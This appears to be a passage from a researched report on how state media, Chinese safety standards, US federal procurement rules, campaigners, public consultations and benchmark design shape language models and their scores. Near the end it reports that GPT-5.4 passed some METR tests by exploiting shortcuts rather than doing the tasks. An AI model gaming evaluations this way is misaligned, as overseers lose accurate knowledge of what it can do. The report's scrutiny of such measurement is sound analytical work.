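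Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* compared 38 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, so that the national press would account for much of the text in that language. It tested GPT-5.5 with questions about each country's politics in the local language and in English. It found that the less free a country's media, the more often the local-language answer was kinder to those in power than the English one.

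The pretraining experiment is the strongest part of this evidence, because the researchers controlled what the model learned from. The comparison of countries is weaker, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and people there may write cautiously even on private websites. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can check how much state media GPT-5.5 learned from. But the stages support each other, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits them all equally well.

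China also regulates training text directly, but its rules bind only companies within its reach, while its newspapers can end up in a model trained in California. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) has since extended the search to state media in 114 languages and found that material in pretraining datasets too. It also examines what happens when a chatbot retrieves these articles while answering. Other researchers could now use the paper's collection of 118 million articles to train two models from scratch, one with state media and one without, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology text. Comparing the models would show how much of the difference between languages comes from state outlets and how much from the rest of a censored web.

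## Governments, campaign groups and invited members of the public

Governments influence AI indirectly through state media, and they also impose requirements on developers directly through laws and purchasing decisions. Campaigners use lawsuits and published rankings, and some developers have invited members of the public to help write the rules. These groups mostly act in the open, so outsiders can often read the criteria they want a model to meet.

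### China's safety standard

China's government has set rules for nearly every stage of training and testing in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It grew out of a technical document of the same name that TC260 (2024), the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024. GB/T standards are recommended, but officials can use this one when companies register a chatbot, so companies have good reason to follow it.

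The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the others concern unfair business practices, privacy and similar rights. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a draft from October 2023 already contained the 31 risks and the main rule on sources.

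That rule applies to websites, data vendors and open datasets. Before collecting from a source, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect anything from the source. After collection, the company samples again and applies the same limit. Because the rule covers whole sources, it can exclude much more than the offending pages. For example, if a foreign news site has 100,000 articles and an assessor thinks that 6,000 of them harm China's image, the company can't use the other 94,000 either.

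The company must also filter the material it keeps. If it uses foreign text, it must combine that text "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard gives no ratio. Foreign text here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The company may use purchased data only if the vendor vouches for its source, quality and safety, and it must review the vendor's evidence. An appendix explains how an assessor can check the result.

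| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training items, by hand | 4,000 for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training items, by keyword or classifier | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by keyword or classifier | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
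| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to enforce the first limit. If 5% of a company's text were unacceptable, an assessor would find about 200 bad items on average. The company would pass if the assessor found 160 or fewer, and the chance of that is about one in 500. This assumes that assessors agree on what is unacceptable. They can probably agree on what counts as pornography, but less easily on what harms the national image.

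Raters must be trained and pass an assessment that covers the law as well as the annotation rules. The company must retrain and reassess them periodically and be able to withdraw their permission to work. The person who annotates an item may not review it. For ordinary tasks, someone must check a sample of every batch. If the sample contains an error, raters redo the batch. If it contains illegal or unhealthy content, the company discards the batch. For safety data, a reviewer must approve every item. These checks are stricter than those on InstructGPT's raters, and they should catch more honest disagreement with the official view as well as more careless work.

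### Test questions and refusals

The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the rest. Whoever builds the bank decides how to word the questions, and that can be the company being assessed. The 90% pass mark applies to all the questions together rather than to each risk separately. If three risks have 50 questions each in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 75 questions on them. A model could fail all of these and still pass if it made fewer than about 25 other mistakes.

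Two banks of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses. The first contains questions the model should refuse and must cover the same 17 risks. The second contains questions it should answer and must include China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to answer most of the questions in the second bank, and its answers have to avoid the 31 risks, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything to do with Chinese politics. This probably pushes developers to teach the model an acceptable account of Chinese politics.

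Some of the companies that have to meet the standard also helped to draft it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Other drafters include universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. There is good reason to consult companies, because they know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in rules that they can meet and that smaller rivals may find expensive.

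It is uncertain how much the standard changes models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in its notes on the translation that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and often release new models. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes the standards as a response to the leadership's concern about objectionable output, but leaves open how far companies will comply. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics more often than foreign models did. This is consistent with the standard having an effect, but the comparison cannot separate that effect from those of earlier rules, the censored web and companies' own caution.

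### Federal purchasing in the United States

The US federal government has used its position as a customer to influence AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids it to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy this last requirement by disclosing material such as its system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

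The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, often called a card
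- instructions or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask the vendor about training that affects accuracy, system prompts, content filters, work done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Neither list mentions rater guidelines or preference data, though an agency could still request them when asking about a model's later training. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It is not binding for national security systems, though OMB encourages its use there.

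OMB's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor might request one speech in favour of a tax cut and one against it, then compare how often the model refuses each side across many such pairs. But the vendor picks the pairs, and a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to pick topics its model handles evenly. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

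The two principles can also conflict. A model that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would do well on a paired test but fail the requirement to be truthful.

### From two principles to a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the June draft, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the version issued at the end of September.

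| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | No manipulation in favour of any dogma, whether through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts | GSA dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments |
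| Government tests | GSA need not reveal its benchmarks | GSA must reveal them only if it penalises a contractor for bias | GSA may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs | Up to a share of the contract that GSA sets | Up to 25% of the order |

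The June draft would have put many contractors in a difficult position because they resell or build on another company's model. These contractors can change the system prompt but not the training data. Pullin and colleagues point out that the model's developer may have no contract with the government and may not know that it is supplying the government. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

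GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can use the clause immediately, and it takes effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA plans to include it in an update to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November. The executive order remains in force, so agencies must still apply the two principles even though the clause hardly mentions them.

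### Neutrality or a viewpoint

The government bases its case on its duty as a buyer. Officials will rely on these models for facts, and the order describes cases where a developer's social aims seem to have made a model less accurate. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another model answered that "misgendering" someone would be unacceptable even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. xAI included the same question in the sample prompts for its tutors. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and developers can sell whatever they like to other customers. People of any party could also accept the order's requirements for truthfulness, candour about uncertainty and disclosure of the system prompt.

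The main argument against the order concerns its definitions. Its only example of ideological dogma is DEI, which it says includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both and disagree about them. A model that explained this research fairly might well satisfy the first principle, but an official could still accuse it of breaking the second. The order names no dogma of the political right, so it reads more like one side's complaint about the other than a general rule.

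The issued clause is closer to a general rule, and some critics of the drafts welcomed it. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the removal of most references to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the new version was less open to political use, but said that an administration with an agenda could still interpret words such as "objectivity" broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

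Her question matters because the answer depends on the test items. GSA has a reasonable motive for keeping its benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train on it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark treats left-wing and right-wing content alike. The Chinese standard is more open in this one respect, because its list of forbidden content and its pass marks are public. GSA could publish the criteria while keeping the individual items secret, or let an outside body with members from both parties review the items.

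Nobody can yet measure how the clause affects models. A developer might retrain its main model to win federal work, which would also change the version the public uses. Or it could write a separate system prompt for government customers, which is much cheaper and would leave the public version unchanged.

### A settlement and a scorecard

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. They did not disclose any payment.

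Starbuck had objected to a false statement about himself, which Meta could have corrected without taking his advice on politics. He campaigns on the subject on which he advises, and Meta had a lawsuit to settle when it chose him. A company may still reasonably consult its critics, and a conservative adviser might notice failings that its staff overlook. Meta and Starbuck said in a joint statement that the company had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias, but both had an interest in presenting the settlement as a success. They have not published his recommendations, so outsiders can't tell whether he has changed any guideline, dataset or answer.

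Other campaigners try to influence developers by ranking their models. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that fights antisemitism, published *Generating Hate* in March 2025. It asked four models 8,600 times each how far they agreed with statements about Jews, Israel and related conspiracy theories, and found the most bias in Meta's Llama. Meta replied that people usually ask chatbots open questions rather than making them choose from a list of answers. The objection has some force, because a model that picks "somewhat agree" from a list might give a careful explanation if asked an open question. In January 2026 the ADL published an index of six models, in which Claude came first with 80 points out of 100 and Grok last with 21.

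The ADL chose the statements, definitions and scoring in both projects. It knows the subject well, but it also campaigns on it, and alarming results help it attract attention and support. Its index covers anti-Zionist as well as anti-Jewish content, and people disagree about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic. As an invented example, suppose model X scores 90 for its handling of anti-Jewish content and 50 for anti-Zionist content, while model Y scores 75 and 70. X ranks above Y only if anti-Zionist content carries less than about 43% of the weight. The weighting is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Claude and Grok, but it might change the order of models in the middle of the table.

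### Asking the public

Developers have also asked ordinary people what a model should do. The best-known experiment is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own if they wished. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

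The researchers had to decide which statements counted as the public's view. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. For each statement, the method calculates

consensus = p₁ × p₂, where p = (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

with one p for each group. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. Suppose the first group has 800 members and the second has 200. A statement that 90% of the first group and 50% of the second support has 82% support overall but a consensus score of about 0.45. One that 70% of each group supports scores about 0.49 and ranks higher. This protects the smaller group, but it also removes many of the questions on which people feel strongly. The participants did not choose the formula.

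The researchers then removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and rewrote the statements as principles for comparing two answers. The resulting constitution had 75 principles and shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It emphasized objectivity and accessibility more than Anthropic's did, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. Their political leanings were also similar. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. This is encouraging evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but it comes from one small model per constitution and doesn't show which principles reduced the bias.

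Anthropic decided how to use the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026. The participants therefore had a small effect on the product and no way to insist on more.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in various countries, who ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI made some changes, postponed others and rejected some. Because it published these decisions, others can challenge them, but people who rank prepared answers can correct a developer only on the questions it thought to ask.

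The answers on offer can limit which preferences the public can express, even when the developer is trying to capture disagreement. For the Community Alignment dataset (2025), researchers at Meta and elsewhere first surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The people differed much more than the models did. If every answer to the sleep question recommends a clinician, someone who finds that advice tiresome can't vote against it, and collecting more votes won't help. The researchers therefore had a model write sets of answers that expressed different values, and gathered nearly 200,000 comparisons from about 3,000 people.

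They also published the dataset, so a developer that disagrees with Meta can train on the same people's choices. That developer would still decide whose comparisons to include, how to combine them and how strongly to train on the result.

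## How test items, scoring and test setups shape a benchmark score

Like a developer's public consultation, a benchmark provides information only about the questions it includes. Its score also depends on which items its author keeps, who grades the answers and which harness the model uses.

Problems can start with how a benchmark defines what it measures. A software engineer who wants to measure "mathematical ability" may care about accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare a model with a person. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half either had a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and nearly half offered no evidence or argument that their items measured it. They also cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which asked disproportionately about men and Western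 places. A model could score well on such a dataset and still do poorly on questions about the rest of the world.

### Questions that models had to fail

By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, so their scores hardly distinguished them. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data vendor Scale AI set out to build a harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

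Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening and went to human reviewers.

This procedure largely determined the first scores. Suppose a model can answer 800 of 1,000 expert questions, and the organisers keep only the 200 it fails. The same model's score falls from 80% to about zero. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers to randomness, since a model can fail a question once and guess correctly the next time.

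| Model | Helped to filter the questions | First score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Models not used in the filtering may have had an advantage, because nobody had removed the questions they could answer. The advantage seems to have been small for models similar in ability to those used, since Grok 2 scored only 3.0%. Phan and colleagues also warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

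The filter probably had a more lasting effect on the error rate. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, so the question goes forward. Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong official answer, f the share of those that get past the models, and g the share of sound questions that do. The share of wrong answers among the questions that go forward is then

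e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × g)

If 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers, and 95% of those get past the models compared with 15% of the rest, then 25% of the questions that get past the models have wrong answers. These numbers are invented, but they imply that 19% of all submissions get past the models, which is close to the real 13,000 in 70,000. A low error rate among contributors can therefore become a high one in the benchmark unless reviewers catch the mistakes. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

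FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of its own tools and outside specialists to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

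The organisers replied with their own reviews and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers in the whole public set, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the two sides' estimates therefore seems to come from the rule for counting an error.

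There is a good case for the organisers' stricter rule. Several people reviewed each question and its author could reply, and sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some questions also draw on laboratory experience that a literature search would miss. But an author who may have won a prize for a question has a reason to defend it, and the organisers were assessing their own benchmark. FutureHouse also had an interest, because the audit was a demonstration of its search tool.

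Even at the lower estimate of 15.4%, 385 of the 2,500 answers would be wrong, and someone who answered every question correctly would score only about 85%. These errors matter more as scores rise. The organisers have since announced a second version, HLE-Rolling, which they plan to correct and extend regularly.

### Tests that OpenAI designed

Neither organisation behind Humanity's Last Exam entered a model of its own. OpenAI designed both HealthBench and GDPval and runs its own models on them.

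OpenAI developed HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, for judging a model's replies. OpenAI chose its own GPT-4.1 to apply the criteria.

Outside researchers could check GPT-4.1's grading because OpenAI published the physicians' verdicts on thousands of answers. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found a score of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, nearly identical to the 0.709 OpenAI had reported.

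The physicians don't always agree with one another either. In a sample of 52 cases used by *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, their agreement with one another was 0.728. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 81.8% of the variation in their verdicts remained unexplained after accounting for the physician and the criterion. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of this variation may reflect individual physicians' inconsistency. A different panel of physicians might reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

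*GAPS* (2025) also objects to the weights of HealthBench's criteria, because the physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another and nothing links the weights to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* introduces a rival benchmark with criteria generated from clinical guidelines, so its authors gain if HealthBench looks arbitrary. Still, anyone can read HealthBench's published criteria and judge whether the objection is fair.

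An accurate average can also hide what matters most to a patient if a developer publishes it alone. The survey of medical models reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, and that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, beat the older GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the cost. But worst-case performance was a third lower, and the models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

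Judge models can favour related models, so *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second grader when the model and the main grader come from the same developer. Users of HealthBench who keep the original setup don't have this check. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's instructions to apply the physicians' criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. An OpenAI model thus graded a competitor's product. A second grader would have made the grades easier to trust, although this conflict of interest doesn't show that they were unfair.

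GDPval relies more on people. It tests whether models can produce work such as spreadsheets, slides and legal documents as well as professionals do. OpenAI took the nine largest sectors of the US economy and selected occupations in each that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). GPT-4o classified each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, and other professionals reviewed them.

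OpenAI's selection criteria limit what GDPval results mean. The benchmark leaves out manual work, conversations with colleagues, and tasks that require private data or specialised commercial software. Its instructions also spell out exactly what to do. When the researchers shortened them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

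For the main results, professionals compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. They used 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so every occupation counted equally regardless of how many people work in it. Each grader decided how much accuracy, format and style should matter, because there was no rubric with fixed weights.

Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first. Graders rated its work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. OpenAI published the ranking even though its own model did not win, which is fairly good evidence that it did not design the test to put itself first. But OpenAI also benefits from the finding that AI is approaching the quality of professional work, whichever model leads.

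The graders could sometimes guess which model they were looking at, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The score also doesn't measure how badly a model lost. OpenAI asked other professionals to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. These reviewers rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, and thought GPT-5 had done better in 23% of them.

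OpenAI also offers an automated grader based on GPT-5, because an expert needs more than an hour for each comparison. The grader agrees with human experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks. The measure gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from that level, the automated grader's agreement with experts is about three-quarters of the experts' agreement with each other.

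The automated grader agrees less with the experts when grading work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues disclose this, link it to models' tendency to favour their own answers, and still recommend human grading. Outsiders can repeat the tests on the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, but not on the other 1,100.

### Removing the bad items

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, using problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the existing code, and it passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. The projects' programmers wrote those tests to check one specific fix, so the tests sometimes reject other correct ones. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new models.

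In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its own revision of the SWE-bench coding benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. One problem's hidden tests required a function name that its description never mentioned. Another problem's description covered one fault, but the tests checked repairs for three.

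The flawed problems number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so these flaws could account for most of the remaining failures. However, the audit can't establish the error rate for all 500 problems, because OpenAI examined only those that o3 struggled with. If a problem's tests were so lenient that o3 passed every time, even with a bad repair, OpenAI would have missed it.

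OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to probe one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of problems or their original fixes. Memorized information is especially useful when a test is unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a setting recalled from the software's release notes.

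Broken items can change which model appears to be better. For example, if a benchmark has 70 sound items and 30 broken ones, model Y could appear better than model X because it has memorized more of the original repairs.

| Model | Sound items passed | Broken items passed | Score on all 100 | Score on the 70 sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 5 | 65% | 86% |
| Y | 55 | 15 | 70% | 79% |

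Y leads on the full benchmark, but X leads on the items that measure coding ability. The developer of X has a good reason to look for the broken items, and removing all of them makes the comparison fairer.

The developer's choice of which items to examine also affects the scores. Suppose it examines only the items X failed and judges each one honestly and correctly. It finds and removes 25 of the 30 broken items but misses the five that X passed. X now scores 65 out of 75, or 87%. If Y failed those five, Y scores 55 out of 75, or 73%. X's lead is now 13 points, compared with 7 on the sound items alone.

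OpenAI selected its 138 problems in much the same way, based on its own model's failures. It did not publish a corrected ranking, so the selection did not directly improve its position. But a developer that audits a benchmark also chooses which benchmark to examine, when to publish and what to recommend instead. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and cited its own GDPval as a good example of a privately written test.

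Audits by competitors are still useful. A developer can afford to pay six engineers to study one problem, and it has thousands of failed attempts that show where to look. Others can also check the examples it publishes, such as the missing function name, without having to trust the developer. An audit would be more convincing if the developer let outsiders repeat the review and either chose the problems at random or included those that competing models failed.

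OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI deserves credit for reversing its own advice, but its first recommendation would have been more useful after an audit like this.

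The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score 70%. At least ten points of the best score must therefore have come from broken tasks, which means the model passed at least a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share the agents found. The model may have passed other broken tasks from memory or by lucky guesses.

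### One model, two harnesses

Even when the test items are flawless, a score depends on the harness through which the model takes the test. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model explores unfamiliar games and works out their rules. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation reported two very different scores on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

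| Harness | What the model can keep as it plays | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

In the second setup, the model doesn't have to work out the same things again, which helps explain why the better result also cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

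OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness understated what its models could do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. On one game, no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. It makes sense to test the model with these features if customers can use them.

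The argument for the Standard harness is that every model gets the same setup, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The other 37 points come from changing the harness.

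The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page includes results from both setups and explains the difference. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure in its opening and says the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling. The figure is genuine, but readers need to know how each model was tested to compare Astra with another model.

### What OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose

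OpenAI set out how to report such results in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), three months before Astra's release. The playbook recommends that evaluators first decide what they want to show. To find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest realistic setup. To compare models, they should keep tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. By these rules, Astra's 99.9% supports a claim about its best performance, and the two Standard scores support the claim that Astra is better than Sol.

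The playbook asks evaluators to disclose:

- the claim they are testing and enough about the tasks to show what skills they involve
- the exact model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, time, money and number of attempts
- how they tried to bring out the model's best performance
- how they checked for problems that could distort the score, and what they did about them

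The token budget can matter as much as the harness. The playbook cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models' hacking ability, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so that result was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a success was genuine. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts in them. When METR counted only legitimate passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Either estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which successes METR counted.

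GDPval's ranking compares whole systems, by the playbook's standards. The researchers ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so it could use its file-creation features, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. They later raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with better instructions and a setup that included choosing the best of several attempts. These are reasonable ways to show what each system can do, but they make it harder to attribute a small difference to the models themselves.

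OpenAI has an interest in these recommendations because evaluators test its models. It asks them to run at least one baseline for its models through Codex, its coding tool, reasoning that customers are likely to use the same interface. It also suggests that Codex could serve as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding models. Anyone can inspect Codex's code, but OpenAI has probably had more opportunity than its competitors to adapt its models and Codex to each other. Running every model through both Codex and at least one unrelated harness would show whether the choice of harness affects the ranking.

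The advice can also work against OpenAI's commercial interests. A stronger setup may reveal that a model can carry out a dangerous cyberattack, which could delay its release. The detailed disclosure the playbook calls for would also make OpenAI's own claims easier to challenge. However, the playbook's list doesn't include who paid for an evaluation. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and the makers of FrontierMath had agreed to keep the benchmark's funding secret until o3's release.

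## Benchmarks paid for by developers or built by data vendors

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built the FrontierMath benchmark. Its contract with OpenAI required secrecy about the funding and gave OpenAI ownership of the problems. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, according to its January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

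### The contract for 300 problems

OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems on these terms:

- OpenAI owns the problems and receives the solutions, except for those in a holdout set.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not show the problems or answers to anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly reveal OpenAI's involvement.

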